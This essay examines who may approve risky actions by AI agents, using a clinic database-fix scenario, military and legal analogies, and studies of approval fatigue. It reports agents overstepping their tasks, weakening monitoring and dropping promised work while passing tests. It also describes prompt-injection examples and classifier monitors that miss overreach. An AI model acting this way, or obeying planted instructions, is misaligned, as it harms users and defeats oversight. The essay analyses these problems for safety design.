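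An independent officer has no stake in keeping the clinic open, but may be more cautious about fixes than about delays, because people are more likely to blame an officer for a fix that fails than for a delay that lets in an intruder. An officer who is independent of the business may therefore not fully represent the patients' interests.

An organization may also lack the staff to fill such roles. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says cuts have made it untenable to keep a human involved in AI decisions. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee, and compare this to the limit on how many workers one manager can supervise.

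Suppose one officer covers 500 clinics, each clinic's agent asks about one shared-tier risk a month, and each question takes fifteen minutes. The officer would have about four hours of work a day, which one person could handle. But the urgent fix would produce 500 questions at once, or 125 hours of work due by morning. The officer would need to assess the fix once for all the clinics and leave each clinic to decide local matters, such as which patients need a dose checked.

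A second AI could answer all 500 questions in minutes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows this by letting an agent refer a decision to a human, an external workflow or "a more-authorized agent." But the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. The Air Force cyber officer Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, notes that an agent's failure, unlike one soldier's bad day, can affect a thousand others, because many agents may run on the same model.

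The second AI also has no authority of its own, even if it is more powerful. A reasonable compromise is to let it raise an action's tier but never lower it. It could then catch a danger that the first agent had underrated, while a person would still have to accept the risk.

### When the operator decides for its users

Suppose the software company tells every clinic's agent to install urgent fixes without asking. Across 500 clinics, it can expect the fix to scramble the records at two, compared with five break-ins if everyone waits until morning. The policy looks sensible to the company, but the two clinics with scrambled records might have chosen to wait, perhaps because they had unusually many dose checks that week.

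The company could ask each clinic to accept the risk beforehand, but that acceptance would count only if the company stated the danger and offered a real alternative, such as a phone call before any fix. A sentence deep in the terms of service does neither. The clinic also can't accept the risk for its patients, who never signed the contract.

Operators should still be free to be stricter than a user wants. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks such as handling health data need "safety floors," checks that nobody can skip to save time or money. They worry that poorer users could otherwise be left to rely on unchecked agents. A small clinic on the cheapest plan should get the same warning about scrambled records as a large hospital.

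The difficult case is a clinic that refuses the fix while its server puts others in danger. If an intruder could use the server to attack a pharmacy, the owner has no right to accept that risk on the pharmacy's behalf, and the company has a good reason to overrule the owner. Even then, the company could disconnect the server from the pharmacy instead of forcing a fix that might scramble the records.

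### One user for a family or a firm

Bucci and Lu say that authority to act for someone else can come from a role, a contract, a legal instrument, or a relationship that the law recognizes, such as a parent acting for a child, but they don't list living in the same house as a source.

Suppose a parent tells an agent to switch the family to a cheaper internet provider overnight, with a small chance of losing the connection for a day. The parent can accept that risk for a ten-year-old who would miss a film. But the grandmother upstairs wears a medical alarm that needs the connection, and paying the bill doesn't entitle the parent to accept the risk that she falls and can't call for help. The agent should ask her first, or wait until the family has given her another way to call.

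In a small family, the agent can usually ask every adult who faces a serious risk, but it can't do that in a firm with 200 employees. Suppose a manager approves a new payroll system with a 1 percent chance of paying everyone a week late. The manager has authority over the firm's software and money, but a late paycheck could cause some employees to miss their rent. A staff representative should agree first, and might ask the firm to set aside money for emergency advances.

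Agents will often miss such cases, because an account usually names the person who pays and not everyone who relies on it. When starting work, an agent could ask who else depends on the system, and it could ask again before any action that might cause lasting harm.

### Approval down a chain of agents

The clinic's agent might hand the fix to a specialist database agent, which hands the backup to a third agent. The owner has approved one fix with a stated risk, but the third agent may not know that the approval depended on a complete backup, and may skip the oldest records to save time.

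Bucci and Lu want an approval's conditions to be passed on with it, and warn that systems often pass on only some of them. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to pass on less authority than it holds, and only what the next task needs. For example, the backup agent could copy the records but not change them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may give to other agents, because an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging which agents to trust.

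Narrower permissions limit what each agent can do, but the risks can still add up. If the owner accepts a 0.4 percent risk and each of three agents treats that as its own allowance, the total risk is about 1.2 percent. The owner's figure should be a single allowance that the agents divide among themselves. An agent that needs more must ask the owner.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in a delegation chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. For risks to other people, stopping to ask is the relevant option, because promising to pay for an injury doesn't give an agent the right to risk causing it.

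Long chains may produce many approval requests. If an approval covers one exact command, any agent that adapts the command must ask again. The owner could instead approve a small class of commands, such as any read-only backup, and still approve each step that changes the records individually.

### Who draws the lines?

Whoever assigns an action to a risk tier can determine who is asked to approve it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law, the rules under which Congress gives power to expert agencies. Congress knows less than the agencies about their subjects and can't be sure they share its goals. People who delegate to AI systems have the same problems.

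Caputo draws lessons from the rules that govern agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. Agencies must give their true reasons and let the people affected comment on new rules. Under similar rules for risk thresholds, an AI could do the research and propose a figure, though an accountable human might still need to accept or reject it. Caputo suggests that humans, or AIs under close human direction, should design the most critical thresholds.

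The chance to comment is especially useful for the clinic. Nobody can consult 3,000 patients at two in the morning, but the clinic could ask them months earlier how they weigh privacy against the risk of a missed appointment. Their answers could shape the tiers and guide whoever speaks for them at night. Caputo's proposal fits this advance consultation best because it concerns making rules for AI, not single actions by an agent.

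The law so far covers only parts of the problem. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Surapani and colleagues summarize it, requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system. But an owner who can stop an agent hasn't accepted the risk if they have never heard about the scrambled records.

US federal agencies have a more explicit rule on accepting risk. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign. The White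 House's list of memos through June 2026 shows no replacement.

The memo calls for agencies to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level," but only an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement. The officer must first find in writing that following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this duty, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the waiver process came from a Biden-era memo, but the explicit requirement to disclose waivers publicly is new. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," the National Law Review reports.

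An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a system isn't high-impact. For *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April 3, 2026 deadline to meet the requirements for high-impact systems. Some had complied, some had reclassified their systems and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy exempted two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software from the requirements by moving them out of the high-impact category. In August, the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

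Some of these decisions may be right, since an office assistant may rarely determine anyone's rights. But they show how much depends on the classification, just as the truck brakes' rating determined whether the users' representative could object. Neither the agent nor a company that saves money when the tier is low should be the only judge of the agent's tier.

The federal signature also covers a use of AI, not each action the agent takes. A government hospital could sign off in March on an agent to maintain its servers, then face the warning about scrambled records in June. It would still need something like the tiers above to determine who could accept the risk that night.

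### Does the danger-close rule carry over?

No published proposal appears to apply the danger-close rule to AI agents. The most similar proposals come from military writers who want commanders to control autonomous systems.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants the system to include software, separate from the AI model, that enforces the commander's authority. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorization didn't arrive. It could move or collect sensor data without approval, but a human would have to authorize a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Like the danger-close rule, this makes a person decide before an irreversible act. But Oktenli bases the requirement on how critical the target is, and he doesn't set a level of risk to friendly troops at which the commander must decide.

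*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a commander who sends an autonomous ground vehicle to help a casualty. The commander sets the acceptable risk and the events the vehicle must report, and the vehicle plans within those limits. This is closer to advance authorization than to signing off on a single attack. A War on the Rocks article on supervising agentic aircraft proposes a manual that expresses risk as a probability, based on how hard a task is for the agent, not the human.

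Nichols argues that a commander must answer for every risk that agents take. Agents can pass tasks to one another, but an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind for a court to judge, so responsibility stays with the commander. Nichols tested these ideas on a hobby project with agents that search for cheap computer hardware, in which Nichols was both the commander and the person who would lose money. Nichols admits that such a project doesn't translate to combat.

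The military comparison works less well when a company decides for its customers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the standard definition of command and control, in which a "properly designated commander" exercises authority over "assigned and attached forces." The law gives a lieutenant that authority over the soldiers under their command. Nobody has assigned a clinic's patients to a software company, and an executive's approval doesn't give the company a lieutenant's authority over them.

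Commanders also train for these decisions, while a clinic owner may never have seen a risk estimate for a database. The soldiers they endanger usually stand to gain from the attack, but a company may gain from a risk that only its customers bear, for instance by cutting its night staff and letting agents install fixes unsupervised.

The procedure for accepting risk is easier to transfer to AI agents than the authority to accept it. An agent can stop at a set level of risk, tell a named person what could happen and to whom, and wait for a clear answer. But the operator must first establish that this person has the right to decide for the people exposed. That right can come from a contract, a professional role, a law or the consent of the people exposed.

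Unlike soldiers, patients can also refuse an arrangement before the emergency. The federal memo asks agencies to let people opt out of AI pilot programs when possible. Similarly, the clinic could tell patients at registration that an agent maintains the appointment system, and offer a printed schedule to anyone who doesn't want to depend on it.

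## Does human approval reduce the risk?

Asking a named person to approve an action makes it safer only if that person can recognize a bad request and is willing to refuse it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how often people recognize and refuse bad requests. They found that people approve nearly everything and often miss the requests they should stop.

### How often people say yes

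In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, which is more informative because it shows that they can say no. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

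Many programmers admit that they don't read an agent's permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. But 77 percent said they look harder at requests to change files, delete them or gain extra privileges.

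### Can people spot a dangerous request?

To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Claude Code's automatic classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937. The testers caught just six that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have stopped 943.

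The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a clinic owner would be with the clinic's records. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Other researchers ran smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, some of which broke the user's instructions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers an agent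 whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in finished code | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | A request that broke the user's instructions | Half of 12 requests | 45% |
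| Yan | 34 people approving every action | An action beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

Reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest, and bad requests are presumably rare in ordinary work too. The tasks differ too much to show that rarity was the cause. Some of the actions in Yan's study were also fairly harmless. For example, 88 percent of its reviewers allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

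Asking reviewers whether they are sure wouldn't help much. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

### Habit and hurry

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

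Tired users may also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically.

A visible failure can restore people's attention, though perhaps not for long. When the agent's code had just failed an obvious test, programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an operator who planted false alarms to keep reviewers alert would have to do so often.

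The evidence on time pressure is weaker, because none of these experiments varied how long reviewers had. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Programmers who dealt with the hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but some of the extra time went into repairing the code.

One proposed remedy for hurried approvals is to have people set standing rules in advance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they would still have to make those decisions when the agent asked. Clinic owners may be just as reluctant to decide in advance which risks an agent is allowed to take at night.

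### What the reviewer can't see

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request doesn't show that the report contains the full invoices, just as the brief at Arghandab didn't show that the soldiers on the ridge were friendly.

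Hossain and colleagues used cases like this to compare four ways of presenting a request. They gave each version to 20 people, who made 12 decisions each.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
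| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 bad requests.

The fuller displays also made people slower and slightly more likely to refuse good requests. These drawbacks are minor for an email that can wait, but refusing a good fix at the clinic leaves the server open to intruders.

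Better information doesn't help if it comes from an agent that has misunderstood the danger, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Hossain and colleagues therefore take their facts from separate software that records what the agent did. They also tested this software as an automatic block, without human reviewers, on two small AI models. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model and from 58 to 7 on the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the records were incomplete, the models completed only 77 percent of legitimate tasks.

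Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier did worse on real cases when it could see the agent's messages and tool results. Even without them, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's approval of something smaller as approval of the dangerous action. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

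A trustworthy log can show the clinic's owner that the agent made a backup and ran a test, but not whether the chance of scrambled records is really 0.4 percent.

A clearer display can also make reviewers overconfident. According to Hossain and colleagues, one interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence. They report a similar trade-off from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent for eight more. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid manipulative web pages, but it narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice if their own display misstated the consequence.

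### Approving a plan

A plan lets a reviewer consider the whole job before any of it happens. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that sets out a coding agent's plan in parts: what it will and won't change, what it assumes, which alternatives the agent rejected and how to check each stage. Developers can comment on any part and send the plan back for revision. The agent starts work only after they accept the plan.

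Sixteen participants each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fourteen said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes. The study compared two ways of reviewing a plan, so it doesn't show that participants would prefer a plan to separate prompts.

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the software. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes, compared with 8 in the ordinary mode. Felder and colleagues didn't plant any dangers in the plans, so their study can't show whether the extra ten minutes would prevent harm.

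Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans. They kept 31 of the 33 commitments that participants had added to Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. One agent using an ordinary plan stopped after the server work and left out the promised web and mobile features, yet its code passed every test of the required behavior.

Accepting a plan gives permission for a particular proposal. Felder and colleagues write that it "does not certify the plan or predict the code." It doesn't show that the assumptions are true, that the agent will do what it proposed, that the reviewer understood everything, or that the reviewer had the right to decide for other people.

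Suppose the clinic's owner approves a plan to back up the records, install the fix and compare every appointment with the original. If the comparison tool fails, that approval doesn't cover installing the fix without the comparison. Felder and colleagues want agents to seek approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence changes. The agent should therefore check that the tool works before touching the live records, while the owner can still say no.

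### When everyone is responsible

People who share a job may each assume that somebody else is watching for danger, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and exceeding the cost limit.

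With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. An agent that wrote one part often treated a failure elsewhere as outside its job.

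Group discussion helped some models, but not reliably. It wasn't enough to have the agents review one another's work or to tell every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements.

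This supports naming one person to accept a risk, but that alone may not be enough. In another version, the programmers had to report any safety concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do. This also put one agent in charge but didn't close the gap. A likely reason is that the manager depended on programmers who seldom looked for problems, while the safety lead had to examine the whole system.

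A commander who initials a danger-close attack is in some ways more like the project manager, because the commander depends on the controller's reports. Whoever accepts a risk should therefore also have a duty to question the reports and the power to change the plan. For example, the clinic's doctor could ask for a separate list of urgent cases.

The comparison with people is only suggestive, since Srinivasan and colleagues studied AI agents, all Claude models. When the agents built a news recommender in a second task, a safety lead and written requirements again worked best. But the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

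### Would fewer prompts be safer?

If people approve requests by reflex, asking them less often might make them safer. Anthropic has some evidence for this from real use. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users generally choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

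In Yan's study, by contrast, participants who set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking actions that went beyond the task was about 20 percentage points lower. When a prompt for such an action did appear, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for participants who were asked about every action. Part of that difference arises because participants who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so the prompts went to more permissive participants. But the rules still let more unwanted actions through overall. A day of 18 actions may be too short for approval fatigue to set in.

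The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic's classifier blocks dangerous actions itself, so it can make a session safer even if the user is no more alert than before. Yan's participants mostly chose rules that sent the unwanted actions back to them for approval, and then approved those actions. Removing a prompt makes people safer only if something else stops the bad actions the prompt would have caught.

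As a rough calculation, suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a user reviews all 1,000 and catches dangerous ones at the rate of Anthropic's testers, the user would stop one or two. Now suppose a classifier reviews the actions first and sends only the suspicious ones to the user. With the 89 percent detection rate from the same study and the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported in March, it would send about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If the user refused 76 percent of the dangerous ones, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best display, the user would stop about seven of the original ten.

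The classifier would stop about nine if it blocked everything it flagged. Letting the user overrule it is therefore somewhat less safe, and makes sense only where a flagged action may be worth its risk. The clinic's fix may be worth its risk, but the classifier has no authority to accept that risk for the patients.

These figures come from different tests, and nobody has tried the combination. They still support reserving prompts for decisions that need a person's judgment. If that meant one question a month, the clinic's owner would have little chance to get into the habit of saying yes, but also little practice at answering. The clinic could make up for the lack of practice by rehearsing the decision during working hours.

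## May an agent accept the risk itself when nobody can be reached?

The clinic's server still has the flaw, and the fix could still scramble the records. The agent asked for an answer by 2:45, but at three o'clock nobody entitled to accept either risk is available. The owner hasn't answered the phone, the software company's night desk is closed, and the out-of-hours doctor is busy with a patient.

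An agent that can't reach anybody could refuse to act without approval, act only if somebody had approved this kind of action beforehand, or do whatever it thinks the owner would want. Military practice offers guidance on the first two options, and medicine and law on the third.

### Waiting for approval

Before a pilot releases a weapon, anyone on the radio can and should call an abort whenever they think it necessary, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The rules for aborting are much stricter after release, because the weapon has to land somewhere.

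Suppose a family approaches the farm building while a guided missile is on its way there. The crew may divert the missile only under a plan that the supported commander approved before launch. The plan must state the circumstances that would justify the diversion, and the commander must consider the ground in between. The crew repeats the plan back, and the controller confirms that the diversion is "approved as briefed." Otherwise, the missile stays on course under the rule that "silence is not consent."

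The rule protects other people whom a diverted missile could kill, though it seems harsh on the family. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that moving the point of impact may significantly increase the danger to civilians and friendly troops. A crew with no approved plan therefore carries out the last decision a commander made, which was to hit the farm building.

The clinic has no such decision to rely on, and if the owner's silence isn't consent, the owner has agreed to neither the fix nor the wait.

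The rule is at least predictable, so an owner who knows that the agent will never touch the live database alone can plan for that, for instance by paying for an on-call technician.

### Permission given beforehand

When soldiers defend a position, they plan "final protective fire" in case the enemy is about to overrun it. Their commander chooses a strip of ground just in front of them, and the artillery and mortars stand ready to fire on it immediately, ahead of any other request. For a battery of 155-millimeter howitzers, the strip is about 300 meters long and 50 meters deep. An observer first has the guns fire 400 to 600 meters from the friendly troops, then moves the fire to within 200 to 400 meters, inside the usual danger-close distance for artillery.

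The commander can therefore weigh the risk before the attack, knowing where the shells will land. During the attack, somebody only has to see that the enemy has crossed an agreed line and call for the fire. However, observers at an Army training center found that units consistently failed to plan and rehearse final protective fire properly, and some hadn't planned it at all.

The clinic's owner could prepare in the same way. During working hours, after consulting someone who speaks for the patients, the owner might write:

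> If the database's maker warns that intruders are using a flaw, call me and my deputy twice, ten minutes apart. If neither of us answers, save a separate list of patients who need a dose check this week, and close every outside connection except the doctors'. Then install the fix only if the backup restores correctly and the maker puts the chance of scrambled records below 1 in 100. Make no further changes after 8:00.

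With this advance authorization in place, the owner has accepted the risk, and the agent only checks that the conditions hold.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an edition of its rules that the company replaced in October 2026, suggested keeping such permissions in a structured record that could list the tools an agent may use, its spending limit and the latest time it may act. Every permission had to include a timer, after which the agent would stop until somebody confirmed a new one.

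An expiry on the agent's permission matters more when nobody is watching. A controller who clears a pilot for several attacks at once still monitors them and can call an abort. At the clinic, nobody can interrupt the agent until the owner wakes up, so its permission should cover less.

Some advance permissions leave more to judgment. A no-fire area is ground, perhaps around a hospital, where a commander has prohibited fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions. The headquarters that created the area can approve a particular mission, and a commander whose troops are attacked from inside the area can fire back without asking. That commander must judge that the troops need immediate protection and must use only the minimal force needed to defend them.

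That exception wouldn't cover the clinic's fix. It requires an enemy who is already attacking, and the agent knows only that intruders are using the flaw elsewhere. If the logs showed somebody copying patients' records at 3:10, the exception would come much closer to applying. Even then, the minimal response would be to cut that connection, not to change the database.

### Guessing what the owner would want

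Doctors often treat unconscious patients who haven't consented. In general, they may do so if the treatment is urgent, nobody with the right to decide for the patient is available, and they don't know of any refusal. They should also do only what can't wait. For example, a surgeon stopping internal bleeding shouldn't also repair an old knee injury while the patient is asleep.

This is presumed consent, which relies on a guess about what the patient would say. The guess is usually good because nearly everyone wants to survive, and because the person who might be harmed is also the one who would benefit. The clinic's agent, by contrast, would be guessing the owner's wishes about a danger to other people. It would be hard to guess the patients' wishes instead, because a patient with a sensitive diagnosis might care most about privacy, while one waiting for a dose check might care most about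 the appointment book.

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, fits the owner's side of the problem more closely. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives the example of a hotel manager, who can order more stationery but can't rename the hotel.

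An emergency extends this authority. According to the same textbook, agents may then do things that would normally need specific permission, if the circumstances were unforeseen and reaching the principal is impracticable. Putney goes further in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, arguing that an agent with general authority has a duty to act when the principal's interests need protection. The extra authority ends when the emergency does. On Putney's view, a human manager who watched intruders empty the clinic's server and did nothing for lack of permission could be at fault.

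Courts don't grant these powers easily, and inconvenience isn't enough to create an emergency. Agency of necessity, in which an emergency lets one person bind another without authority, is rare, according to an Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters. In an English case that LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* summarizes, a carrier taking tomatoes to a London market found that some had gone bad and sold the load. The owner won damages because the carrier could have asked for instructions when the ship docked but didn't.

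These cases also tend to be about property and money. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1936) considered an employee named Edge, who had no general authority to buy medical services for his employer. The court held that an employee in that position could still commit the employer to pay for an injured person's urgent treatment. It did not decide whether the injured person had accepted the risks of treatment.

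The Supreme Court of Iowa (1923) explained that emergency authority usually grows out of the agent's job and the obvious needs of the moment. By that reasoning, the clinic's agent could perhaps hire an emergency technician at the owner's expense. It has a much weaker case for endangering patients' health, because the owner shouldn't accept that risk alone even when awake. (An AI system may not be an agent in the legal sense at all, since the American Law Institute's definition requires the agent to consent to the role. The cases are useful here as a guide to sensible rules, not as a statement of what powers the software has.)

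### What the agent can check

Medicine, agency law and the no-fire exception share several conditions, and the clinic's agent can verify some of them better than others.

| Condition | What the agent can establish at 3 a.m. | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is imminent | Intruders are using the flaw elsewhere | Whether one will attack this server tonight |
| There is no time to ask | Its calls went unanswered | Whether the owner will wake up in ten minutes |
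| Nobody has objected | No message it can read forbids the fix | What the owner told the software company by phone |
| The step is the least intrusive one | Which of the options it has considered is easiest to undo | Whether it has missed a better option |

The agent's best evidence that nobody could be reached is its record of unanswered calls. But an agent that called an old number once could also truthfully report that nobody answered, much as the carrier could have said that the tomatoes' owner had given no instructions. The clinic should therefore decide in advance whom the agent must call and how often.

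The evidence is weakest on whether harm is imminent, the condition that would justify acting. A doctor can see that a patient is bleeding and a commander can hear machine guns, but the agent has only its own rough estimate of the danger and a notice about other people's servers.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required an agent to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user. It said "no exceptions apply," even if going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. If two of OpenAI's fixed rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing.

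OpenAI recognized that instructions often leave gaps. If the user's goals were unclear, an agent was supposed to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If it still wasn't sure, it could make reasonable assumptions while "steering clear of significant unapproved risks." An agent that is unsure which hotel to book can do this, but the agent at the clinic can't, because every option carries a significant unapproved risk. It also can't be sure whether an instruction to keep the system secure already covers an urgent fix.

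In the October 2026 revision, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that a model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate." But a model may not treat its guess about what the user would decide as the user's decision, so the agent can't accept the risk while the owner is asleep.

Anthropic's preference for reversible work over idle waiting is more helpful at three in the morning, because it gives the agent something to do besides installing the fix. But it doesn't authorize the agent to accept a serious risk on the patients' behalf.

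### Who decides that it's an emergency?

Even a fairly accurate agent will raise mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough, so an agent with emergency powers could use them far too often. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software company's agents look after 500 clinics, and that at any one clinic, waiting would let in an intruder on one night in 100,000. That is about two real emergencies a year across all the clinics. If each agent also wrongly declared an emergency on one night in a hundred, there would be about 1,800 false ones. If the agents responded each time with a change as risky as the fix, about seven clinics a year would have their records scrambled for no reason, to prevent at most two break-ins.

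Attackers could also stage an emergency. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user tells an agent to follow the security updates on a company's internal website. Somebody has tampered with the page, adding instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. OpenAI says the agent should ask the user whether those instructions are genuine. If the agent could skip this question whenever the matter seemed urgent, the attacker could avoid it by claiming an emergency. OpenAI also told its models not to reinterpret its rules in response to a claim that thousands of people will die otherwise.

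An agent can misjudge an emergency even without an attacker. OpenAI's agents have taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, and an agent's pursuit of a task could lead it to conclude wrongly that a delay was dangerous.

A serious objection is that an agent without emergency powers will sometimes let people come to harm it could have prevented. Putney's duty to act reflects this concern. If the danger from intruders is spread evenly over the night, waiting from three until eight still has an expected loss of about $4,200, compared with $800 for the fix.

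But the harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. If an agent wrongly closes a clinic's outside connections, for example, some patients can't book online until morning. That suggests letting agents use their own judgment for steps that are easy to undo and add little risk for anyone, while requiring advance authorization for anything that could do lasting harm.

Under this rule, the clinic's agent shouldn't install the fix, because the owner never wrote the instruction that would allow it. It should save the list of patients who need dose checks, close every outside connection except the doctors', and keep calling. Waiting was already safer for the patients' health, and if closing the connections removes four-fifths of the remaining danger, the expected loss from waiting falls to about $830, roughly the same as for the fix.

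## Who answers for the harm once the risk was accepted?

Suppose instead that the owner answered the phone at 2:30, read the agent's message, talked to the out-of-hours doctor and approved the fix. The fix scrambled the records, and a patient who missed a dose check ended up in the hospital. The owner had accepted a 0.4 percent risk with good information and was unlucky.

An owner who approves the risk becomes the person who has to explain that decision. The approval doesn't settle whether the owner must pay for the harm, or whether the software company can now refuse to pay.

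### Blame, discipline and liability

Blame is a judgment that somebody behaved badly, so it should depend on what they knew and could have done. This owner seems to deserve no blame, but an owner who approved the fix without reading the message would deserve some, even if every record survived.

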